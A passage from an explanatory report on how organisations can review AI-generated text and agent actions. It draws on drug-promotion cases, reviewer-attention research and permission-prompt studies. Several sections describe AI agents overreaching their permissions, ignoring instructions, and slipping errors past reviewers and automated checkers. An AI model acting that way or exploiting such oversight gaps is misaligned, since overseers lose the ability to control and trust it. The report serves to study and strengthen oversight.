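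The harm also depends on whether the organisation can undo the error. It can't recall an email or a printed leaflet. It can correct a web page in minutes, but only once somebody notices the mistake. AbbVie's expired page stayed up for more than eleven months, and Viatris may have been using its inhaler video for about four years before the FDA objected. The organisation should treat an error as permanent if readers are unlikely to spot it or complain about it.

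Some of the developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study already sorted their work this way. One read and approved every line of code that other people's systems would depend on. Another, building a demonstration that nobody would use in earnest, was happy to let the agent "just run wild". A large organisation can't leave this sorting to each reviewer's judgement. It needs written categories based on things software can identify, such as topic, audience and channel, and the people who want the material released shouldn't be able to choose its category. Drug companies face the same difficulty when they list which kinds of material need review by only one discipline.

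Reviewing reusable text once saves far more time than sorting does. Suppose 1,200 of the 2,000 daily answers could come from a library of 300 standard passages. Reviewing the library at half an hour per passage takes 150 hours in total, while checking the 1,200 answers separately takes 80 hours every day. Within two days, the library saves more time than it took to review, even though reviewers spend 30 minutes on each passage instead of four minutes on each answer.

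This only works if software inserts the passages word for word. If a model rephrases them, the approval no longer covers what the customer reads, and "may reduce" can become "reduces". A correct passage can also answer the wrong question, which is a new kind of error. When the facts change, somebody has to update the library promptly, because one outdated passage will reach every customer who asks about that subject. Theramex's prescribing information failed in this way.

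An organisation can also restrict what the system produces, so that some errors never reach a reviewer. Dhanorkar and colleagues call this "a priori control" and found that developers used it alongside planning the work with the agent, reviewing the result and, rarely, watching it run. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete. A system that answers customers might pass every question about doses to a pharmacist, or block any percentage that does not appear in an approved source. Separate software enforces such limits more dependably than an instruction in the prompt because, as another developer said, the agent sometimes follows instructions and sometimes tries to "go on a tangent".

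Here is one way to combine these choices within the same 30 hours. The numbers are again assumed.

| Kind of answer | Answers a day | What people read | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety advice, doses and refusals of money | 150 | All of them | 10.0 |
| New wording on other subjects | 650 | The 250 that the screen ranks highest, and 30 at random | 18.7 |
| Approved passages, inserted word for word | 1,200 | 20 at random | 1.3 |
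| Total | 2,000 | 450 | 30.0 |

Reading a random 20 of the 1,200 standard answers is meant to show whether the library and the software that selects from it are still working. It protects almost nobody directly, because the other 1,180 answers go out unread. Random sampling is therefore a poor choice for the answers in the first row, where a single error could injure someone.

### Limiting what reaches the reviewers

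The other way to match output to review time is to produce less. With 30 hours of review and four minutes per item, an organisation can release 450 fully reviewed answers a day, and it may find that many of the other 1,550 were not worth much. An organisation that runs its own model can reduce the output itself. Conferences and journals don't control how many papers people send them, so their experiments show what happens when a limit is imposed on other people.

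STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of the last two years. In *Explaining the New Policies*, its committee predicted 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and perhaps many more without new rules, because AI had made it easy to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee therefore limited each author to five submissions, ended anonymity and made all the papers public. STOC's public list has 1,665 papers, about twice the earlier number.

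The total might have been higher without the limit. But the limit affected only people who would have submitted more than five papers, so it couldn't reduce submissions from many newcomers with one paper each. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, limited anyone who had never published at a major conference in the field to one paper, and everyone else to 20. According to STOC's committee, ICLR still had 60,000 submissions for 2027, up from 20,000 the year before.

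STOC requires every paper to come with a talk of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the work. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers don't have to watch the talk, but they can reject a paper solely because it is poor. The extra work falls on the submitter, and reviewers spend time on the talk only if they want to. A company could similarly require whoever submits a piece to mark the sentence in the source that supports each claim, since someone who can't do this probably shouldn't be submitting the piece.

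Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, develops these limits into a general proposal, starting from the same arithmetic as the capacity calculation. If V is the number of items, L the time each needs and C the time reviewers have, then reviewers can review everything thoroughly only if V × L ≤ C. In the example, V × L is 133 hours and C is 30, so reviewers can cover 22.5% of the load.

Naito then argues that hiring can't keep up for long. If the load grows by a fixed percentage each year and the number of reviewers grows by a fixed amount, the load eventually exceeds what they can review. If the load grows 30% a year and capacity doesn't otherwise grow, doubling the number of reviewers delays that point by only 2.6 years (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.3). More accurate models don't necessarily help either. If AI triples the number of applications to an agency and better screening halves its error rate, harmful approvals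 still rise by half.

His remedy is to control the flow without anyone judging whether the content is good. Human judgement would use up the time he wants to protect, and a model's judgement could be wrong. The proposal has three parts:

- A score estimates how long an item will take to review from things a program can count, such as claims, words and references.
- A cap fixes the total hours that reviewers spend in each period. Whatever they don't finish waits for the next period, and nobody may hurry to clear the queue.
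- Anyone who wants to submit more than a set allowance, or an unusually heavy item, must pay for each extra item with their own time.

To compute the score, the institution divides each count by the median for ordinary items and treats any result below one as one. It then raises each ratio to a power, which serves as its weight, and multiplies the results together. Suppose a typical promotional piece has 4 claims, 5 references and 600 words, and a marketing team submits a slide deck with 12 claims, 10 references and 3,000 words. The ratios are 3, 2 and 5. If every weight is one, the score is 30, which would mean the deck needs thirty times the usual review. If every weight is one third, the score is about 3.1. Naito acknowledges that nobody has validated such a score, and wants each institution to set the weights from its own records of review time.

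To make submitters give up time, he describes having them wait two hours or more per item in an office that checks their identity. He doesn't recommend this, and offers it only to show that a mechanism could take submitters' time for each item without using reviewers' time or judging content. He acknowledges that rich submitters could still hire other people to wait for them.

The cap is the most useful part for an ordinary organisation, because excess work builds up in a visible queue instead of causing an unseen decline in quality. In the example, though, 103 hours of unfinished work would join the queue every day, and after 20 working days the six reviewers would need another 69 days to clear it. The cap therefore only works if the organisation also produces less or decides openly what to release unread.

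The score is harder to defend as a guide to what reviewers should read, because it measures effort rather than harm. Johnson & Johnson's misleading remission claim took only a few words and would barely have raised any piece's score. A company could use the score to schedule its reviewers' week, but it would have to set its risk categories separately. The score is also easy to evade, since a language model can shorten a text to fit any limit while keeping the same number of claims. Naito expects this and calls his proposal a way to buy time.

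How much time his design would gain is uncertain. Naito ran 100,000 simulations with randomly chosen growth rates, comparing his design with hiring and training alone. The load typically overtook capacity in year five with hiring alone and in year eight with his design, which lasted longer in 91% of the runs. But he had to assume the ranges, and there are no data on how far the score would reduce the load or how soon people would learn to beat it. When he assumed that it cut the load by half and that the effect faded within five years, his design lasted longer in only 20% of runs and was overtaken sooner in 31%. The limit on submissions held up better, and never did worse than hiring alone as long as it took no money away from reviewing.

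Naito restricts the proposal to fields where anyone can submit, such as patents, courts and academic journals. A company that controls its own model is outside that group, but its reviewers may be in a similar position. If every marketing team and national office has its own AI tools, each can add to the committee's queue with almost no effort, and a weekly allowance per team would make sense. The company should also check whether it is rewarding volume. At the company that He and colleagues studied, management had set the target of twice as many pull requests.

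### Machine checks ahead of the reviewer

The best evidence that software can direct human attention comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this standard reading or to a system in which AI determined whether one or two radiologists read the images. The AI also helped the radiologists detect cancers.

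With AI, the radiologists caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. The false alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups. Cancers found between screenings, which include those the radiologists had missed, numbered 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could easily be chance, but the trial did rule out an increase of more than 20%, as it was designed to. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of examinations went to a single radiologist and the reading workload fell by 44.3%. That is close to the 45% fall expected if 90% of examinations get one reading instead of two.

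This is much stronger evidence than anything in the software studies, because the researchers assigned women at random and measured the catch rate directly. It still doesn't justify leaving 1,550 answers unread. A radiologist read every woman's images, and the AI's sorting determined only which images got another reader. The trial also can't separate the benefit of better sorting from the benefit of the AI's help with detection. And missed cancers are usually discovered later, so the researchers could count them. A misleading sentence in a customer's inbox may never be noticed, so an organisation has to look for the errors its screen has missed.

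So far, programmers use AI in code review more to understand changes than to choose which ones to examine. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of the developers surveyed used it to understand a pull request or guide their review, but only 25% used it to decide which changes within a pull request deserved attention, and 13% to choose between pull requests. The study found no support for the idea that using AI for review removes the difficulties that come with AI-driven volume. Its interviews suggest that developers with too much to review turn to AI for help.

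Software can check exactly for many of the failures in the UK and US drug promotion cases. A program can compare prescribing information with the current official text, block publication of a page whose approval has expired, and list every phrase that has disappeared since the last version. These checks take seconds and involve no guesswork, so an organisation should run them on everything before a person sees it. A language model can attempt harder questions, such as whether a reference supports a claim, but its answer is a judgement that may be wrong. A model might well have noticed that the web page Amneal cited was not about Alymsys.

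The model that checks may make the same mistakes as the model that writes. Suppose the checker catches 90% of the 40 defects a day in the capacity example, so it misses four. Now suppose that half of the defects have a cause that affects both models, such as an outdated product description that both use as their source, and that the checker catches only 10% of those. It misses 18 of them and two of the others, so 20 defects get through instead of four. If the organisation had tested the checker only on defects without a shared cause, it would still believe the catch rate was 90%.

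People are easily reassured when two systems agree. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues about giving the same prompt to two agents and feeling more confident when their answers were similar. Agreement is good evidence if the agents tend to make different mistakes, but weak evidence if they were trained on similar data or given the same faulty document. Using another company's model as the checker may help a little. It would help more to give the checker a current official text that the organisation obtains separately, and to test the checker on real errors that people have found in the generator's output, including errors that came from the sources.

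People can measure how good an AI checker is by examining a sample of its decisions, and the size of that sample depends mainly on how precise an estimate they want. Sampling 1,000 items gives nearly the same precision whether the model writes 20,000 answers a month or two million. Checking the checker can therefore remain manageable as the volume grows, as long as the organisation repeats the test when the model or the subject matter changes. Naito is too pessimistic in rejecting the use of AI to verify AI. He argues that a checker that can make mistakes needs checking too, and that because a person is accountable for the result, the chain must end with a human reviewer who has the same limited hours as before. He is right, though, that a signatory can't tell from a good average whether the particular piece in front of her is sound.

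The UK rules on drug promotion apply to each individual piece. In guidance last revised in June 2025, PMCPA (2025) told companies that requirements such as certification "cannot be fulfilled solely by the use of AI". A company may use AI to support compliance but keeps all its responsibilities under the Code, and the PMCPA expects it to have suitable policies, training and a risk assessment. If AI is relevant to a complaint, the Panel may consider how the company governs that AI. A UK drug company therefore can't use a screen to decide which promotional pieces a signatory can skip, but it can use one to decide which pieces deserve a second reader or a full committee meeting, much as the Swedish radiologists did.

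The word "solely" leaves the same gap here as it did in data protection law. A company could let software check every claim and reference, then have the signatory sign after seeing a page of green ticks, and still not have relied solely on AI. The guidance doesn't specify how much of the software's work the signatory has to repeat. But the signatory still has to examine the final form of the piece, and looking only at the ticks doesn't meet that requirement.

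## Why reviewers miss errors and how to keep their judgement independent

A reviewer with enough time, the right source and the authority to reject an item can still miss an error. Her attention may fade over a long session. People also overlook rare errors, approve repeated prompts out of habit, and defer to an automated verdict they have already seen. A manager needs to know which of these is happening, because a remedy for one can make another worse.

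Psychologists describe a reviewer's performance with two quantities. *Sensitivity*, written d′, measures how well she can tell defective items from sound ones. Her *criterion*, written c, measures how much evidence she wants before she stops an item. In the standard model,

catch rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x. Suppose that d′ is 3 and c is 0. The reviewer catches 93% of defects and wrongly stops 7% of sound items. If c rises to 1 and her sensitivity stays the same, she catches only 69% of defects and wrongly stops 0.6% of sound items. With 1% of items defective, her override rate falls from about 7.5% to 1.3%. Her manager would see fewer disputes and might take this for an improvement, although she now misses more than four times as many defects.

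### Attention over a long session

In experiments the psychologist Norman Mackworth published from 1948, Royal Air Force observers watched a clock hand for two hours and reported each time it jumped two positions instead of one. After the first half hour they missed more jumps. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) notes that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or eliminated the decline. Urging the observers to be more attentive had no effect, so an email reminding reviewers to stay alert probably won't help much either. *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) still calls the decline one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, but its cause remains in dispute.

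Specialists doing their normal work don't always miss more as they go on. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed the work of 360 experts who read mammograms from over a million women in the English screening programme. The share of cancers they caught did not fall over 200 consecutive women, a run that took most experts more than two hours. From the start of the run to the 200th woman, they also got faster, from about 74 to 55 seconds per woman, and sent fewer women for further tests, from 4.66% to 3.24%.

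Breaks partly undid this gain. After 20 minutes or more away from the screen, the experts again recalled more women, without finding more cancers. In a programme that screens two million women a year, the difference between the two recall rates means 28,400 extra recalls. A rule that forces reviewers to stop every half hour can therefore increase false alarms without helping them catch more errors.

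The experts chose when to rest, so tired ones could stop before their performance suffered. This may be why the study found no decline, and it is a reason to let reviewers decide how long to work before taking a break. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also describe a Norwegian study of 148 radiologists, which did find a small drop. Over the first 100 cases, the radiologists found 5% fewer cancers and raised 19% fewer false alarms, as one would expect if they had come to need stronger evidence before flagging a case. In a study of airport baggage screeners, those who worked for up to an hour, with a break if they wanted one, caught as many simulated threats as those who worked for 20 minutes.

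These experts were all reading images, and the typical mammogram decision took 36 seconds. A reviewer comparing a long leaflet with its sources works more slowly and has to remember more, so her organisation can't assume that she will stay accurate for two hours. It can check by plotting the share of errors she catches against the time since her last break.

### Errors that seldom occur

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues varied how often the target appeared in a visual search. People missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. The rise is close to the one in the example above, where only the criterion changed.

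A large body of later work supports that explanation. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers' criterion for reporting one rose by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while their sensitivity did not reliably change. Radiologists and security officers did not differ reliably from novices. The true effect may be smaller, because smaller studies tended to report more extreme results and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

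*Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that mammogram readers missed 30% of cancers when the cases were mixed into ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12% when cancers were common. This is the best evidence that the effect of rarity matters outside the laboratory, since the readers were experts and the images were identical.

Reviewers may miss a rare type of error even if they often find other types. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Likewise, a reviewer who corrects punctuation all day may still pass a wrong dose because she hasn't seen one for months.

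Reviewers therefore catch a smaller share of defects when the model improves. Suppose that an upgrade cuts the defects in 10,000 outputs from 500 to 100, and the catch rate falls from 85% to 70% because defects have become rare. The organisation now releases 30 defects instead of 75, a fall of 60%. If the catch rate had stayed at 85%, it would have released 15, a fall of 80%.

A higher criterion may not fully explain why people miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of displays, and attribute most misses of the rare targets to wandering attention. The two explanations are hard to tell apart in ordinary records because, as Klein and Feltmate point out, someone who stops attending for a while reports fewer real targets and fewer false ones, which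 looks much like a higher criterion.

### Habitual approval

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users for permission before running most commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed before starting work. The 97% approval rate proves little by itself, because most of the commands were probably harmless.

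In a more informative experiment from the same article, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in the session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Automated checking blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that the software had allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. Adding these testers as a second check would have raised the share blocked by about half a percentage point, so their review would have been nominal.

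Anthropic published these results to justify replacing the prompts with its own software, and it gave no false alarm rate for the testers or the software in this experiment. The testers were professionals, but they weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. People who reached 50 prompts may also have been fast clickers from the start. And because there was only one dangerous command among dozens of safe ones, the experiment can't separate the effect of habit from the effect of rarity.

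Smaller studies of AI agents suggest the same thing. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who decided on each request as it came up approved 96 of the 238 actions that went beyond what the agent was supposed to do. Only 3 of the 16 agent users in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they used the "Always Allow" button just to make the prompts go away.

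Reviewers miss errors partly because they are bored, and partly because they approve actions without seeing what those actions will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had approved everything in advance, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files (some reports fell into both groups). For example, a request to run a script called "setup" looks routine, but the user can't see what is inside it. People who learn nothing from reading prompts have a good reason to stop reading them, and reminding them to concentrate won't change that.

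A long run of approvals also doesn't show that a reviewer has come to trust the system. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners handle permissions, suggests that people may approve requests because they are tired or need to keep working. A company that relaxes its checks because reviewers "always approve anyway" may be relying on approvals they gave because they were tired.

### Deferring to the machine

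Automation bias can affect a fresh reviewer on her first item. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes a 2010 review in which Parasuraman and Manzey examined studies of pilots, medical staff and military personnel. They attributed both passive reliance on a machine and unchecked adoption of its advice to how people divide their attention.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. The researchers gave half the physicians unaltered recommendations and gave the other half a set with errors inserted in three of the six. Physicians with the unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with the flawed advice. After adjustment,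 the gap was 14 percentage points.

That average includes three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the second group scored about 62% on the other three (2 × 73.3 − 84.9), 23 points below the first group. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether doctors given flawed advice scored lower than they would have with no advice.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 questions each unaided, then showed them an AI system's answer with its sources and let them revise. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as the doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. But in the 48 cases where a doctor had been right and the system was wrong, the doctor gave up the right answer 17 times.

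Other experts seem to have resisted better, but they had few chances to be misled. In the randomised trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists lost accuracy after seeing the AI's prediction in only 32 of 5,264 observations, or 0.6%. The study attributes 12 of these strictly to the adoption of a wrong prediction. The AI was wrong only 120 times, so those 12 are one in ten of the cases where it could have misled them. An organisation that reports automation bias as a share of all items will always get a reassuring number if its model is accurate.

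In a different pathology task, experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a sample. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that they changed their answer to agree with the AI in 67 of 560 assessments. The change was right in 29 cases and wrong in 38. Time pressure did not affect how often they made a wrong change, which stayed at about 7%, but it made the resulting errors larger.

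These were practising experts, but they worked on test cases that affected no real patient. The written cases in Pakistan and the dermatology questions come closest to reviewing generated text, but the doctors there were looking for one correct answer. A leaflet can be wrong in many places, or wrong only because it leaves something out.

### Fluent text and convincing sources

Language models write smoothly even when they are wrong, and people often say this makes readers believe them. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* includes the claim but doesn't test it. An organisation could easily test it by putting the same factual error into a polished paragraph and a clumsy one, giving each to half of its reviewers, and comparing how many in each half catch the error. If far fewer catch it in the polished version, reviewers should probably work from a bare list of claims before they see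 the prose.

The evidence about sources is better. Chanda and colleagues asked doctors whether the sources supported the system's answer, whether or not they believed it. When the system was wrong, doctors who had been right kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no source supporting the system's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought a source supported it.

Sources also accounted for much of the improvement in doctors' answers. Doctors who had been wrong adopted the system's correct answer 77% of the time when they saw support for it and 34% when they didn't. Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign the support, so some doctors may have judged a source favourably because the answer had already persuaded them. A source that seems relevant can still mislead a careful reader, as did the correct figure that the Tremfya advertisement took from FDA-approved text.

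The errors that remain after a model is trained may also be unusually hard to see. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which concerns AI systems doing safety research, argues that if people train a model on their own judgements, its remaining mistakes will resemble those that people do not spot. This is an argument and not an experimental result, but a simple example shows how much it could matter. Suppose a model makes 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 30% of the subtle ones, or 60 of the 100. Training then removes 40 of the obvious errors and 10 of the subtle ones. If the reviewers still catch the same share of each type, they catch 21 of the remaining 50, and their overall catch rate drops from 60% to 42%.

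### Telling the causes apart

Each cause leaves a different pattern in the records, although something harmless can usually produce a similar one.

| Cause | What the records show | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Fading attention | The catch rate falls with time since the last break and recovers after it | Reviewers put difficult items off until later |
| Rare errors | Reviewers miss mostly the types of error they seldom meet, and false alarms fall along with catches | The remaining errors are subtler |
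| Habitual approval | Decisions take a few seconds whether the item is short or long, and the catch rate falls with the number of prompts | Practised reviewers get faster without missing more, as the mammogram readers did |
| Automation bias | Reviewers catch an error when they see no machine verdict but pass the same error when the machine has passed it | Few alternatives, if the organisation assigns the verdicts at random |

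*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends logging how long each approval takes, how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal, and what the screen showed them. Those logs can show that a reviewer approves everything in two seconds. Detecting most of the patterns in the table also requires knowing which items were defective, which means planting errors or rechecking a sample.

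### What the remedies achieve and cost

Automation bias can persist even when reviewers judge before they see the machine's verdict, which is the most obvious protection against it. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, the doctors all committed to an answer first but still gave up 17 of 48 correct ones. The benefit of AI advice doesn't seem to depend on the order either. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors did better than with conventional resources whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second.

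The stronger reason for having reviewers judge before they see the AI's answer is that it leaves a record. An organisation that keeps each reviewer's first and final answers can count how often the AI's output led reviewers to correct a mistake and how often it led them to make one. Without the first answer, it can see only that the reviewer and the AI agreed at the end. The drawback is that the reviewer has to do the whole job before she gets any help, so the AI saves her no time.

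Judging each item before seeing the AI's findings may also help reviewers keep their skills. Someone who always starts from the machine's findings gets little practice at finding errors alone, and may be of little use when the machine fails. A 75-minute trial can't detect a loss of skill. To check for one, an organisation could withhold the AI's findings on a random tenth of items and track the share of errors each reviewer catches in them over a year. If those items take twice as long to review, total review time rises by 10%.

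Noticing an error doesn't always affect the decision that follows. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system that rates teaching videos. They caught 44% of the errors researchers had planted, with a false alarm rate of 10%, and did better on large errors (55%) than small ones (29%). Yet they revised their own ratings about as often after a wrong output (21%) as after a correct one (17%). A review form should therefore have separate questions about whether the machine was wrong and what should happen to the item.

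Explaining the AI's output to reviewers has a poor record of helping them catch its errors. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* also summarises, clinicians became less accurate when the AI's recommendations were systematically biased, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. Explanations take time to read, and a wrong answer can come with a plausible explanation. Confidence scores have a similar weakness, because the reviewer sees another verdict before forming her own. Even when the scores are accurate, one in twenty items labelled "95% confident" are wrong on average, which is worse than the 2% defect rate assumed in the capacity calculation. The scores are more useful for deciding which items to send to reviewers than for display on the review screen.

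Training isn't enough by itself either. Every doctor in the Pakistani trial had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, and the flawed advice still lowered their scores. Both groups had the training, so the trial doesn't rule out that it helped somewhat. Training six reviewers for 20 hours each would take 120 hours, or four full days of the team's capacity in the earlier example.

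Researchers have tried many ways to help people find rare targets, and most have failed. Searchers still missed rare targets more often than common ones when they were forced to wait before answering, when the display was split into two parts, and when an eye tracker showed them where they had not yet looked. Filming them improved detection overall but did not narrow the gap between rare and common targets. Studies disagree on whether adding a second searcher helps, and doing so roughly doubles the cost.

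Mixing known targets into the work has done better. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. The researchers added 50 displays with feedback to 250 real ones. Some students saw the extra displays spread through the work, all with a T, and others saw them in a single block, where only half had one. Both versions raised detection in the real displays. Students also spent about 8% longer on displays without a target, on top of the time for the 50 extra displays. False alarms stayed rare in this experiment, but *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that they rose in an earlier one that used blocks in which targets were common.

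Adding targets mainly helped people find targets of the same kind. A company that plants only spelling mistakes should expect its reviewers to get better mainly at catching spelling mistakes, and if it is worried about doses, it has to plant wrong doses. Becker and colleagues concluded that the extra targets worked because people came to expect more targets, not because of the feedback. The company also has to be careful with feedback, because Caruso and colleagues found that giving it after every item makes the effect of rarity worse, probably because a reviewer who is told "correct, nothing wrong here" hundreds of times learns how seldom anything is wrong.

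Changing the question can also help. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment by Taylor and colleagues, who asked people which item in the display most resembled the target instead of whether the target was there. With that question, people no longer missed rare targets more often than common ones. But they picked an item in every display, even those with no target. When other researchers also asked whether the chosen item was a target, the extra misses came back.

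For text, the equivalent is to ask "which claim here has the weakest support?" instead of "is anything wrong?" A reviewer can't answer that without looking at the claims. This is a more useful way to force justification than a compulsory comment box, which reviewers can fill with the same phrase every time. But the second-question result suggests that she may find the weak claim and still approve it, so a different person should sometimes decide what to do about the claims she names.

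Whether fewer prompts would reduce habitual approval without weakening protection depends on what replaces them. In the first randomised sample of *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people who wrote permission rules in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than people who answered prompts. Only 16 participants wrote rules, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Ordinary users may write rules that are too loose. Rules that a specialist writes once and tests could do much better. Anthropic's software, which also spared users most of the prompts, blocked far more than its testers did.

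Rotation between tasks is harder to assess. A change of task may work like a break for someone whose attention is fading. But if text reviewers resemble the mammogram readers, they will be slower and raise more false alarms each time they return to a task. Hourly switching would cause this several times a day, so it would be sensible to start with longer blocks and shorten them only if the catch rate falls towards the end of a block.

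### One leaflet on two screens

Suppose a language model has written a 600-word leaflet for patients about a blood pressure tablet. It makes 12 claims and has four faults:

- It says to take two tablets once a day. The official information says one tablet twice a day.
- It says that most people have no side effects, and refers to a trial that tested half the usual dose.
- It leaves out the instruction to stop taking the tablets and get help if the face swells.
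- It opens with three cheerful paragraphs about getting back to normal life and puts every risk at the end, so a patient may conclude that the medicine is harmless.

On one version of the review screen, a green banner above the leaflet reads "No issues found". The software has checked the spelling, the reading level and whether each claim has a reference, but the reviewer sees only the banner, not what was checked. She has seen the same banner on each of the last 60 leaflets, and nearly all of them were fine. She skims the text for 40 seconds and approves it. She might notice the wrong dose if she happened to know the correct one. Nothing on the screen would lead her to the other three faults, and the banner suggests that somebody has already looked for them.

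On the other version there is no banner, and the work comes in four steps.

1. She reads the leaflet as a patient would receive it. Before seeing anything else, she writes down how well a patient would expect the tablets to work and what the patient would think could go wrong. This is a question about the net impression, and no check of individual claims would answer it.
2. The screen puts each claim beside the passage that is supposed to support it, and asks whether the two concern the same patients, dose and outcome. The passages on dosing come from the official information, which the company obtains separately from the model.
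3. A list shows every warning in the official information and where it appears in the leaflet. The swelling warning has a blank beside it.
4. Only now does she see what the software found. She may change her answers, and the system keeps both versions.

She should catch the wrong dose in the second step and the missing warning in the third. She is less likely to catch the side-effects claim, because the trial report does state that most people had no side effects, and the doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study often gave way to a wrong answer when a source seemed to support it. The question about dose is there to help her catch this, but she still has to read far enough into the passage to find that the trial used half the dose. She is least likely to catch the problem with the cheerful opening, since a pharmacist who knows the risks may not notice how little the leaflet does to convey them.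 A few patients could read the leaflet and answer the same question.

*Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (Jerry, Moreno and Martínez, 2026) describes software that applies a similar process to medication instructions. It sends instructions to a reviewer when, for example, they contradict the medication record, lack a safety warning or are too hard to read. Reviewers check that the instructions keep the meaning of the source, are accurate and make sense to the intended patient, and patients can rate how easy they are to understand. The paper reports no results from users yet, so the design is promising but unproven.

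The longer review would take ten minutes, fifteen times as long as the skim, assuming three minutes for reading, one for the written impression, four for the claims (20 seconds each) and two for the warnings. The six reviewers in the capacity calculation, who have 30 hours a day between them, could check 180 leaflets a day.

It will also raise more false alarms, because she now makes 12 separate decisions about claims and could wrongly object in any of them. If she wrongly objects to 1% of sound claims, and her mistakes are independent, she will hold up about 11% of leaflets whose claims are all sound (1 − 0.99¹²). A colleague could settle most of these objections in a minute or two by rereading the claim and its passage, which is much quicker than reviewing the leaflet again.

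## Giving reviewers the authority to refuse and escalate

Reviewers need authority as well as time and information, and they need to be able to use it without being penalised. An organisation therefore has to decide in advance who may approve an item and what happens when that person refuses.

### Who may approve

An approver needs to know the subject well enough to spot errors, and should gain nothing from the item's release. This rules out whoever ordered the text or wrote the prompt, much as the UK code bars the person who drew up an advertisement from certifying it. It also rules out anyone whose bonus or sales target depends on how much goes out, and anyone who relies on such a person for promotion. A small company may struggle to meet the last condition because everybody reports to the same founder. Its teams could review each other's output, or it could pay an outsider to review the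 riskiest items.

Approvers should also be free to hand back an item they don't understand. Contract workers who rate answers from Google's Gemini model used to be able to skip prompts that needed specialist knowledge. In December 2024, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, Google told their employer, GlobalLogic, that they should stop skipping these prompts and instead "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note. Google replied that the ratings do not directly affect its algorithms, and these workers don't decide which answers reach the public. The same instruction would do more damage in a sign-off, because a lawyer who understood only half of a medical answer would still have to approve or reject the whole answer.

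### What the signature covers

The signature should attest to specific things that the reviewer did and believes. For a text with sources, the statement could read:

> I read this text as it will appear. I compared each claim with its source and looked for each required warning. I believe the text is accurate and will not mislead the people it is for. I had the time and information I needed, and I was free to refuse.

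Most of this concerns what the reviewer did, because her confidence is poor evidence. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an experiment on how people oversee AI agents, participants often remained highly confident after missing a defect that caused no visible failure. Seeing the previous round's outcome did not correct their confidence.

The record also has to identify exactly what she approved, so it should include the text, the versions of the prompt and reference documents, and the dated version of the model. Many providers also offer models under an alias, a general name that stays the same when they replace the model behind it. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, repeated some runs unchanged about five months later under an alias, and so could not separate the effects of different settings from changes over time. A company that records only the alias will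 have the same difficulty when it investigates an error.

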